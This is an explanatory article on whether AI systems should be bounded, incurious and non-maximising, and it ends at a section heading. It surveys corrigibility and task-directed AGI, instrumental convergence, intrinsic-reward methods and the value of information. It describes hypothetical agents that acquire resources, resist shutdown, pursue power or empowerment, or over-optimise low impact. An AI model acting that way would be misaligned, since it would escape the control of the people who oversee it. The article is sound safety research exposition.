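# Avoiding curiosity, novelty-seeking and unbounded maximisation in AI systems

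## What is being proposed, and the concepts it needs

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do what people intend. Some researchers in the field hold that a safe system should finish the limited jobs people give it and then stop. It should not pursue discovery for its own sake, or endless amounts of anything else, such as money, computing power or certainty that the job is done. If asked to find the fault in a power grid, such a system would report the fault and then do nothing more with the grid. These researchers fear that a very capable system with unlimited goals would always have some reason to take more resources and to stop people from switching it off.

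Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, defines a limited goal, or task, as one that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible while acting in a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always yields a better result. A companion entry, *Task-directed AGI*, applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. The system would follow a series of human orders, each of limited scope, and could check with its user before and during each one. The alternative is a system that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative.

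Some opponents argue that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer. Elon Musk, for example, predicts that an AI bent on understanding the universe would keep humanity around. Others argue that an AI without curiosity could never become very capable. The proposal also faces a commercial obstacle. According to *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, the biggest AI companies have no interest in systems that are safe because they are bounded, since they see general superintelligence as the best way to get the benefits.

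### Agents, rewards and goals

An *agent* is anything that takes in information and acts on it to bring about some result, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does next from what it has sensed: if the battery is low, go back to the dock; if the carpet ahead is dirty, go forward. Engineers can write such a rule by hand, but for harder jobs they usually train it by reinforcement learning. The agent tries things, a program scores the results with a number called the *reward* (say, one point per gram of dust), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The reward is used during training, and the vacuum cleaner may never compute it again once it is in a customer's house.

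A *utility function* also assigns numbers, but to outcomes, and it describes what an agent prefers. Take a traveller who cares about nothing except catching the nine o'clock train, so that catching it has utility 1 and missing it has utility 0. Traffic is uncertain, so she has to compare her options by *expected utility*, which is the utility of each possible outcome $o$ of an action $a$, weighted by its probability:

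$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose a traveller wants only to catch her train. Leaving home at half past eight gives her a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and leaving at eight gives her 99 per cent. If catching the train scores 1 and missing it scores 0, the expected utilities are 0.95 and 0.99. If she is a *maximiser*, an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected score, she leaves at eight. She would even spend the night on a station bench if that raised her chances to 99.9 per cent. If she is a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option above a set threshold, she could leave at half past eight with a threshold of 0.9. Real travellers leave at a sensible hour mostly because they also want sleep and breakfast.

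A *terminal* goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. Agents with very different terminal goals can share instrumental ones. For example, a person who wants to open a bakery and a person who wants to sail round the world both need savings and good health. Bostrom (2012) calls this *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will*. He expects a wide range of intelligent agents to protect their own existence and present goals, improve their thinking and technology, and gather resources, whatever their terminal goals. He also expects them to value many kinds of information as a means to those goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine whether the thesis is true.

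The last concept is the choice between *exploration* and *exploitation*. A diner can go back to a restaurant she knows she likes (exploitation) or try one that opened last month (exploration). She may have a worse dinner tonight at the new one, but if she lives in the town, what she learns may improve many later dinners. She no longer has that reason to try it if this is her last evening before moving away.

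### The reward, the motive and the behaviour

When people say that an AI is curious, they may mean that its training rewarded novelty, that the trained agent wants to find things out, or that it investigates things. People arguing about the dangers of curiosity often switch between these claims.

Suppose engineers give the vacuum cleaner a bonus during training for entering rooms it has seldom visited. This bonus is an *intrinsic reward*, which the training code computes from the machine's own experience and adds to the reward for dust. A motive is a property of the finished machine rather than of the training code, and saying that the machine "wants" something is shorthand for how it chooses. The machine has a curiosity drive if it would collect less dust in order to find out what is in an unfamiliar room. Its behaviour is what a camera on the ceiling would record.

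Any of these can occur without the others. If every house used in training had the same floor plan, the bonus may have produced a machine that follows one fixed circuit of the rooms. In a new house it follows the same circuit and seeks out nothing. A second machine, rewarded only for dust, goes into unfamiliar rooms because the familiar ones are already clean, so it investigates without being curious. A third was also rewarded only for dust, but the unfamiliar rooms in its training houses happened to be the dustiest, and training left it with a pull towards finding out about unfamiliar rooms for their own sake. In a one-room flat, nobody could tell it from the others. These mismatches occur because training strengthens whatever in the policy produced the high-scoring actions and doesn't make the reward itself the agent's aim.

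The second case has experimental support. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to choose among three gambling machines with unknown odds, and rewarded it only for winnings. The odds changed every thirty rounds on average. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play with full knowledge of the odds, the model scored 0.70, while two standard methods with exploration built in by hand scored 0.61 and 0.50. When the odds changed after every round, so that nothing the model learned could help later, its score fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from random play. Its score also fell to about zero when the experimenters cut its memory to the last 32 tokens, the units in which it reads its past actions and rewards. They compare such exploration to that of a child playing hide-and-seek, who checks unfamiliar corners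 because it will help her win later rounds.

The experiment is limited because the model learned from records of random play, and the experimenters filled its memory with more random play before each test, so some of the exploration had already happened by chance. It still shows that a reward without a curiosity term can produce a policy that gathers information when doing so leads to more reward.

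A reward for novelty can also fail to produce much inquiry. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. Play keeps the display on but doesn't reveal the answer. In play, the display responds to button presses with random digits and colours, drawn by a rule the agent already knows, so there is nothing to learn from it. Yet if the agent is rewarded for rarely seen observations over 64 steps or more, every policy that earns the most reward skips inspection. Two rewards for hard-to-predict observations have the same effect.

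The display offers novelty without information, so the two need separate names. *Novelty-seeking* is a motive to reach states unlike those met before, whether or not the agent learns anything. A *curiosity drive* is a motive to gain information for its own sake. Viteri and colleagues prove theorems about the best possible policies for a given reward, but these don't establish what motives an agent trained on that reward would develop.

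So deleting the bonus from the training code doesn't guarantee an incurious agent, and watching the agent explore doesn't reveal much about whether it is curious. A better test would be whether the agent still investigates when doing so interferes with its task and can't help with it. For example, a designer could test whether the vacuum cleaner looks into a sealed room when it has reliable information that the room is free of dust and looking would mean leaving some dust elsewhere.

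### Yudkowsky's list

The fullest statement of the proposal is a list of design principles that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in June 2022 as part of *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, an online novel he was co-writing. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that the story includes a world with plans to create a limited AI in an emergency, using every safeguard its people have come up with. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) announced the list shortly before publishing it and challenged readers to write a better one. He described the principles as the sort "you'd build into a Bounded Thing" that should carry out one task, or one class of tasks, without destroying the world. He was writing the list in a single afternoon, though he had set out some of the principles more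 seriously before.

His name for the general subject is corrigibility. An agent is corrigible, in the definition on the LessWrong forum's reference page *Corrigibility*, if it doesn't interfere with what people would intuitively see as attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to. A 2023 repost, *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, reproduces the list, which has some fifteen entries. Four of them matter most here:

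- *Taskishness*: the AI works on a task that is bounded in space, time, and the knowledge and effort it takes.
- *Mild optimisation*: no part of the AI looks for the best solution, only for an adequate one, and it stops looking once it has one.
- *Bounded utilities*: no outcome counts as vastly better or worse than the ordinary outcomes the AI deals with.
- *Domaining*: the AI figures out only what it needs to know for its task, and preferably thinks about separate subjects separately.

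Other entries call for small side effects and for off-switches in every machine and plan the AI produces. None mentions curiosity. The case against curiosity follows from domaining, which demands more than a lack of curiosity, because an agent that values knowledge purely as a means may still learn a great deal that its operators would rather it didn't.

The list is a specification with no method for meeting it. The fictional setting partly hides this, because the people in the story find it trivially easy to define a system that lets its operators press the off-switch and doesn't try to make them press it. LessWrong's reference page still describes that as an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky acknowledges the gap in his announcement, where he says ideas such as low impact are easy to propose and harder to solve.

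In reply to Yudkowsky's challenge, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a list was the right kind of thing. He would rather know what about a system's training or operation makes it corrigible, and he didn't see what a designer would do with a long catalogue of properties like "shuts down when asked". Another commenter, who offered a rival list, said that such principles are for the human designers, and that some would be dangerous as targets for the AI itself. Low impact, for example, is meant as a limit, but an AI ordered to reduce its impact as far as possible would push that to an extreme. In an example from Yudkowsky's list, it might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies, so that the cure changes less. The same commenter conceded that a system built on principles like these probably wouldn't do anything directly useful, at least at first.

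### Why curiosity and maximisation come up together

Neither curiosity nor maximisation has a natural stopping point. Answering one question usually raises another, and an expected score can nearly always go up a little. But they are separate properties. A curious agent may not be a maximiser, like a reader who will pick up any decent book on a strange subject but puts it down at bedtime. A maximiser may also lack curiosity. An AI that makes as many paperclips as it can will study metallurgy to make more of them, but will spend no effort on learning a fact that could never change one of its decisions.

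An agent that gathers information out of curiosity can be hard to tell apart, from the outside, from one that gathers it to serve another goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Because it maximises expected utility, it keeps testing the clips and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, even though each test adds less than the one before. By this stage it is only collecting information, yet it has no curiosity drive that a designer could remove, because it collects each result only to serve its goal of making 32 paperclips.

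Changing how the agent chooses would help. A satisficer that accepts 99 per cent confidence as enough could stop after a test or two. But that change wouldn't remove a curiosity drive. An easily satisfied agent that wants knowledge for its own sake might end each inquiry early and still keep starting new ones.

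## Curiosity and novelty-seeking as quantities an agent is rewarded for

Whether a curious agent would ever run out of things to investigate depends partly on what its designers count as curiosity. Researchers have written down several intrinsic rewards since 1990, and all of them enter training in the same way, as a bonus $i_t$ on top of the task's own reward $e_t$ at each step $t$:

$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

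The rewards differ in how they compute $i_t$. Some shrink to zero once the agent has learned its environment, while others can stay positive indefinitely.

### Why designers added a bonus

Trial and error works badly when rewards are rare. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and other objects while crossing rooms full of hazards. Its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random may never reach one, and then there is no rewarded behaviour for training to strengthen.

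Earlier agents that had neither recordings of expert play nor access to the game's internal state found about half the rooms at best. With a bonus for novelty, Burda and colleagues' best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally finished the level. To their knowledge, it was the first to beat the average human score without such help. They also trained agents on the bonus alone, without rewarding them for the game's points. One of these agents found 21 rooms, and in the best setting four out of five runs reached a top score of 6,700. The agents still scored points because a key that scores points also opens the door to an unfamiliar room. These results date from 2018 and took nearly two billion frames of play. They matter now mainly as the reason intrinsic rewards became popular.

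### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere. If $n_t(s)$ is the number of times it has visited state $s$ by step $t$, then

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_t(s)}}$$

Under one reward for novelty, $1/\sqrt{n_t(s)}$, where $n_t(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ up to time $t$, an agent receives 1 for its first visit to a room, 0.5 for its fourth and 0.1 for its hundredth. Some designers use another, $1/n_t(s)$, which falls faster.

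Counting breaks down when the agent sees the world as images, since two video frames rarely match pixel for pixel and almost every state has a count of one. Random network distillation, the method Burda and colleagues introduced, gets round this with two neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers). The target network has random settings that never change, and it turns each image $x$ into a meaningless list of numbers $f(x)$. The predictor network trains on the images the agent has seen and tries to reproduce those lists. The bonus is the predictor's error:

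$$i_t = \|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

The predictor's error is small for images like those it was trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error works as a rough count of how often the agent has seen similar images. Burda and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a few examples of another digit, and its error on new examples of that digit fell as they added more of them to the training set. They concede that a powerful enough training method might find a predictor that matches the target everywhere, which would remove the bonus even for unseen images, but ordinary methods don't do this.

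In Montezuma's Revenge, the novelty bonus jumped when the explorer first picked up a torch, but also when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, because those events are rare too. Burda and colleagues let the agent keep earning the bonus after a "game over". They compare it to a player trying a difficult jump towards a suspected secret room, for whom failure means only the tedium of starting again. Agents trained this way found more rooms.

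### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another family of rewards uses a *world model*, a part of the agent that predicts what it will observe next. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, restates his earlier idea of rewarding the agent whenever reality differs from the model's prediction. The agent then seeks out situations it predicts badly. As the model trains on them and improves, the reward falls, and the agent gets "bored" and moves on.

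Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) made this practical for images in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Their reward is

$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a compact description of the next image, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ is the model's prediction of it, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. An agent trained on this reward alone crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

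Prediction error has a well-known flaw, which researchers call the noisy television. Take the robot vacuum cleaner again, and suppose one room contains a television that shows one of 16 patterns at random every second. Suppose also that the bonus is *surprisal*, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what the robot then observes. Even after the model has learned that each pattern has a probability of 1/16, its surprisal is still $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits every second, or 14,400 bits an hour, as long as the television is on. Next to the television is a cupboard that always holds the same object, which could be any of 16. The robot earns 4 bits the first time it looks inside and nothing after that, so if it maximises surprisal, it will stay in front of the television.

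Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has observed before step $t$, and let $\theta$ stand for the hidden facts about how its environment works. For an ideal predictor, expected surprisal splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_t \mid h_t)] = I(s_t;\theta \mid h_t) + H(s_t \mid h_t,\theta)$$

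$I$ is the information the observation is expected to give about $\theta$, and $H$ is the randomness that would remain even for an observer who knew $\theta$. The uncertainty about what the first look into the cupboard will show is all $I$, while the uncertainty about what the television will show, once the model knows the odds, is all $H$.

The experimenters also trained agents with surprisal as the reward. In Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code from feedback, these agents did about as well as agents trained directly to find the code. The experimenters then added a colour that scrambled the feedback of any guess containing it, and the surprisal agents did worse than random guessing.

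Pathak and colleagues had tried to filter out the noise. They note that an agent watching leaves move in a breeze will never predict every pixel, and that the leaves don't matter to it. So they trained the description $\phi$ only to support guesses about which action the agent had just taken. Leaves don't help with those guesses, so the training doesn't push $\phi$ to include them. The filter works less well on randomness the agent causes itself, such as when it tosses a coin, because the agent's action then affects the coin.

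Pathak and colleagues point out that visit counts can also fail when an agent watches television static, since every frame is a state it has never seen. Random network distillation avoids unpredictable targets, because its target network always gives the same output for the same image. Its bonus for static fades faster if the predictor generalises better from old frames to new ones.

### Paying for what the agent learns

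Schmidhuber's own remedy in 1991 was to reward improvement in the model's predictions and ignore the size of the errors. This is *learning progress*. In its simplest form it compares the model before and after training on an observation:

$$i_t = \log p_{\text{after}}(s_t) - \log p_{\text{before}}(s_t)$$

Static produces large errors but no lasting improvement, so the reward stops. He tested the idea in a world of 100 states that responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The agent soon concentrated on the places where it could learn something, so its model's errors about the fixed rules fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

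Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restated this in terms of data compression. Newton's law of gravity lets a physicist record many observations of falling apples in far fewer symbols, and the saving measures how much the law explains. If $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to store the history $h$, the reward is the number of bits saved when the program improves:

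$$i_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Both programs must compress the same history, or the agent could earn reward by collecting data that are easy to compress. The agent earns nothing in a dark room, where its observations are already trivial to compress, or in front of static, which no program can compress. Schmidhuber uses the theory to explain science, music and jokes, but leaves safety aside. He assumes better explanations can only help, and says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

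Learning progress is hard to measure. Measuring it fully would require retesting the model on the agent's entire history after every improvement, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it.

*Information gain* rewards a change in the agent's beliefs. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis $\theta$ about its world and updates these probabilities after each observation. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) define the bonus in *VIME* as

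$$i_t = \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\theta \mid h_{t+1}) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid h_t)\big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new beliefs differ from the old ones. Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and an observation rules out four of them. The probability of each remaining hypothesis rises from 1/8 to 1/4, and the divergence is 1 bit. Watching static earns no reward because it doesn't change the agent's beliefs. Real agents can't list every hypothesis, so VIME approximates the beliefs with a neural network that keeps a range of plausible values for each of its weights.

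Theorists have also studied agents whose only goal is knowledge. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau describes an idealised agent that needs no teacher and tries only to explore its world completely. A version that maximises surprisal gets distracted by noise, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced surprisal with information gain and proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information. It learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes. It also avoids traps it couldn't get out of, presumably because there would be little left to learn inside one, so an agent rewarded only for knowledge already has some reason to protect its own future.

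### Which rewards run out

Suppose a robot knows that its charger is in one of eight rooms, each equally likely. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The information it expects from each observation equals the expected drop in this entropy, and when the drops are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta \mid h_t) - H(\theta \mid h_{t+1})\big] = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta \mid h_T)\big] \le 3$$

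The robot could halve the possibilities three times, or look into the rooms one by one. Either way, its expected total is at most 3 bits, however long it operates. With an unreliable sensor, it may revise its estimate several times and collect more than 3 bits on a particular run, so the limit applies only to the average over many runs.

Curiosity in the sense of information gain is therefore bounded for a fixed question, but a reward for unseen states is not. If every step leads to a new state, the visit-count bonus is 1 at every step, forever. If the number of states is fixed, the bonus shrinks with repeated visits, but the total keeps growing. A million visits to one room add up to about 2,000 under the square-root rule and about 14 under $1/n$. Designers often give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, which makes an endless sum finite but doesn't create a point at which the agent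 stops seeking more.

The 3-bit ceiling offers only limited reassurance, because it depends on the size of the question. An agent curious about all of chemistry starts with enormous uncertainty. It may also keep encountering new questions. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a place full of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress will learn to ignore the blue boxes and keep opening red ones until none are left.

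A more capable learner finds patterns where a weaker one finds noise, so the same curiosity reward would keep it busy for longer. For example, the digits of pi look random to a predictor that only tracks statistics, although a short program generates them all.

The way a reward is implemented can also remove its upper limit. Houthooft and colleagues noticed that information gain shrinks towards zero as the model learns, so VIME divides each gain by the typical size of recent gains. A typical discovery late in training therefore earns about the same reward as one at the start, even if it contains a hundredth of the information. The 3-bit argument limits the theoretical information gain but not the reward the agent receives.

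Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) measured several of these quantities in real play for *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*. Adults and children played Crafter, a game like Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal, and artificial agents trained in the same game. Information gain per episode, which the researchers estimated from how often a player had tried each action in each situation, fell for the human players as they used up the easiest observations. The variety of situations that players met rose quickly and then levelled off. A third quantity, *empowerment*, kept rising steadily. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next:

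$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S';A \mid s)$$

Empowerment measures control, because it is high where different actions reliably lead to different results. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that rewards for advanced exploration should prioritise control. This suggestion is uncomfortable for anyone worried about AI systems that accumulate power, since the designer would be replacing a drive that fades with a drive for influence. However, the steady rise in empowerment is partly a product of how it is measured. The measure adds up empowerment over all situations and assigns almost none to those a player hasn't tried, so the total tends to grow as the player tries more things.

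### Curiosity rewards for language models

Designers have carried these ideas over to language models, though the bonus doesn't always concern the world outside the model. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), a training method from 2025, is an example that Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*. It gives a model a bonus based on the *perplexity* of its own response. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, perplexity is

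$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log p(y_k \mid y_{<k})\Big)$$

A response has a perplexity of 2 if the model gave each token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gave each a quarter. A perplexity bonus favours answers the model was unlikely to produce, which can stop training from settling too early on one way of solving problems. But the bonus rewards novelty in the model's output, and an answer can be very unusual for the model without providing information about anything else.

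Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, pay a model for learning about the person it is talking to. A tutor, for example, keeps a belief $b_t$ about the student's learning style, and a function $\phi$ scores how good that belief is. After each turn the model receives

$$i_t = \gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t)$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the factor by which training discounts each later step. In tests with simulated users, the trained model drew out more about their preferences and adapted to them better than a model trained without the bonus.

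Because of the form of this bonus, all the later terms cancel over an endless conversation, and the discounted bonuses add up to $-\phi(b_0)$. This total depends only on what the model believed at the start, so no behaviour can increase it, and the bonus doesn't change the best policy. In a conversation that stops at turn $T$, a small term $\gamma^T\phi(b_T)$ is left over unless the designer sets it to zero. A designer could therefore use curiosity to speed up learning without making a curious agent the ideal result of training. But the theorem covers only the best policy, and real training may stop well short of it, leaving some of the habit of asking questions.

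Elmoznino and colleagues, in June 2026, took up a more basic problem. Learning progress normally requires retraining the world model after every observation, which is slow. A language model also learns *in context*: its internal settings stay fixed, but its predictions improve as it reads more. They asked whether this could replace the retraining, and proposed the reward

$$i_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\big]$$

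where $\rho$ is the model's prediction and $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the history with observation $t$ blanked out. An observation earns reward to the extent that later predictions would have been worse without it.

There is a proof that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions matches information gain in every environment. One difficulty is that the present state usually helps to predict the next one. If an agent sees a ball at the top of a staircase, it can better predict that the ball will soon be on the second step, but it has learned nothing new about how balls behave. Under the proposed reward, the agent is also rewarded for this better prediction.

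The difficulty disappears when earlier trials don't affect later ones, as in Mastermind, where the feedback depends only on the current guess and the hidden code. In such cases, the reward approaches information gain as the number of later observations grows. Agents trained on this reward kept choosing informative guesses after the experimenters added noise. But the predictors were networks trained for each game, and Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated, so the method may not carry over to an ordinary chatbot.

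### Whether current agents investigate at all

Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, argue in their paper that today's language-model agents don't explore curiously. These agents draw varied samples from a fixed network, and changing how randomly they sample, or what they read first, doesn't update any model of the environment. The paper would reserve the word "curious" for systems that meet four commitments, and adds a fifth for open-ended curiosity:

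1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. These predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes there.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the context window, the stretch of text that the model can read at once.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

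Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that merely samples generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its notes. A curious agent predicts what each possible experiment would show under each rival hypothesis, runs the one that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. CDE does not meet the first commitment because its bonus concerns the model's own text.

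They consider three objections. The first is that in-context learning is already learning from observation. They grant that it may meet the first two commitments, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions for what it will learn from them, and that it loses the improvement when the context fills up. The second is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that running a command and reading its output need not improve any prediction. The third is that reinforcement learning does change a model's settings. They reply that this usually happens between tasks, too late to affect what the agent investigates next.

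The reply about timing is convincing for most current systems. The demand for lasting memory is easier to dispute, because a patient who forgets each day by the next morning can still be curious during the day. The headline claim is also stronger than the paper's own rules allow. Amayuelas and colleagues hold that curiosity is undemonstrated where the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, which is a weaker claim than saying it is absent. An ordinary language-model agent is such a system. The Mastermind agents show that a network with fixed settings can direct its exploration well. Amayuelas and colleagues count that work as a step towards the third commitment, but one that works only where actions don't change the environment.

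They propose a behavioural test for such cases. Among actions that are about equally useful for the task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the experimenter switches off the intrinsic reward. This test is easier to pass than one in which the agent has to give up some task performance to learn, so an agent with only a weak curiosity drive could pass it.

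Some existing systems come close to meeting the first four commitments. WorldLLM, for instance, keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment responds, revises them as it goes, and acts to find out more. Learning progress proved hard to estimate, so WorldLLM got its best results with prediction error as the reward, even though that reward can keep an agent watching random noise on a television.

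The fifth commitment matters most for whether curiosity has a limit. An agent that meets only the first four investigates a subject people give it, so if that subject is fixed and finite, the amount it can learn is too. An agent that also meets the fifth can choose a new question whenever it answers the last one, so the limit on what it can learn from each question no longer limits the total. Amayuelas and colleagues treat this as a research goal that no system has fully reached. The closest they found is AutoDiscovery, which chooses its own questions but only about datasets people supply.

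## Whether an intelligent agent must value knowledge for its own sake

Designers decide whether to add an intrinsic reward, but some people think designers have no real choice, because a mind without curiosity couldn't be intelligent. An agent can't steer the world without understanding it, they argue, and it can't understand the world without investigating things that puzzle it. Nobody can tell in advance which puzzles will matter, so an agent that investigates only when it can foresee a use for the answer will miss discoveries that a curious agent would make by chance, and it may eventually be destroyed by something it didn't investigate.

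Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, often hears this claim from economists and technologists. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he replies that they use "curiosity" for three things: something people enjoy and value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in working out how the world works. A capable AI probably needs the behaviours, such as noticing when something surprises it and investigating until it has an explanation. But this doesn't show that it will have the drive, let alone that it will care about discovery as people do. Similarly, a robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to avoid walking in front of trucks, because it can't deliver the coffee if one flattens it.

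### What information is worth to an incurious agent

Decision theory has a name for the useful part of curiosity. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do at its goals if it learns something before acting. Let $s$ range over the possible states of the world, $a$ over the available actions and $k$ over the possible results of an observation. Then

$$V = \sum_k P(k)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid k)\,U(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

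The first term is what the agent expects if it sees the result and then picks the best action. The second is what it expects if it picks now.

Suppose an AI manages a wheat field and cares only about the harvest. The usual variety of wheat yields 0.6 of a full harvest. A new variety yields a full harvest if the soil is free of a certain fungus and nothing if it isn't, and the two cases are equally likely. The new variety's expected yield is 0.5, so the AI plants the usual one. A laboratory then offers a soil test that is never wrong. With the test, the AI will plant the new variety and get 1 if the soil is clean, or plant the usual variety and get 0.6 if it isn't. Its expected yield is then 0.8, which is 0.2 more than without the test, so it will give up at most 0.2 of a harvest to have the soil tested.

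A second AI has an added curiosity drive, which gives it a bonus $b$ for learning the result, so it will pay up to $0.2 + b$ for the test. If $b$ is 0.05 and the laboratory charges 0.25, this AI buys the test and ends up with an average of 0.55, less than if it had planted the usual wheat without testing. The objection to the drive applies only to spending above 0.2, because the expected gain in the harvest covers the rest.

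The difference is clearer when the test is less accurate. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.1, but one that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result raises the new variety's expected yield only to 0.6, which the usual variety already offers. The incurious AI won't pay for the 60 per cent test, while an AI that gets the same bonus for any test will still pay up to $b$.

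### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that $V$ is never negative if the observation is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and describes three forerunners. Frank Ramsey had a similar result in an unpublished note, Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

The proof starts with $a^*$, the action the agent would choose without looking. Whatever result $k$ the agent sees, $a^*$ is still available, so the best action given $k$ has at least as high an expected utility as $a^*$ given $k$. Averaging over all the results preserves the inequality, and the average for $a^*$ is its original expected utility. The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing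 tax rates. If it can pick the best scheme for each state separately, it will do at least as well as with one scheme for the whole country.

The proof assumes that looking is free, meaning that it has no cost the agent cares about, including time and missed opportunities. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation, which means replacing $P(s)$ with $P(s \mid k)$ when it learns $k$. Finally, looking must not change how well the actions turn out. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would prefer the novel, but not if she already knew who the villain was, so she rationally refuses to read a plot summary first. According to Wheeler, the received view is that such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. That seems right about the novel, where the cost is lost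 suspense.

A hidden cost is harder to find in a case from Ahmed and Salow. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. By glancing at it, the agent can locate the hand only to within one position either way. Someone offers two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the position is odd and one that pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, the agent values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves positions 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the agent buys the bet on even and loses. If the hand is at an even position, the agent buys the bet on odd and also loses, so it would do better not to look.

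This case depends on a disputed claim about perception. If the agent could tell exactly which three positions its glance had left open, it could work out that the hand was at the middle one. Good's proof avoids the problem by assuming that the things the agent might learn don't overlap. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, found that the theorem also doesn't extend to agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, at least under the plausible decision theories for such agents. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, did extend it to agents who learn from uncertain evidence.

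These exceptions don't support the argument that intelligence requires curiosity, because they are cases where an agent should look for information less often. In ordinary cases, even an agent without curiosity has a reason to accept any free information that might change its decision. Only a curiosity drive would make it look at information that couldn't change the decision.

### Replacing the drive with a calculation

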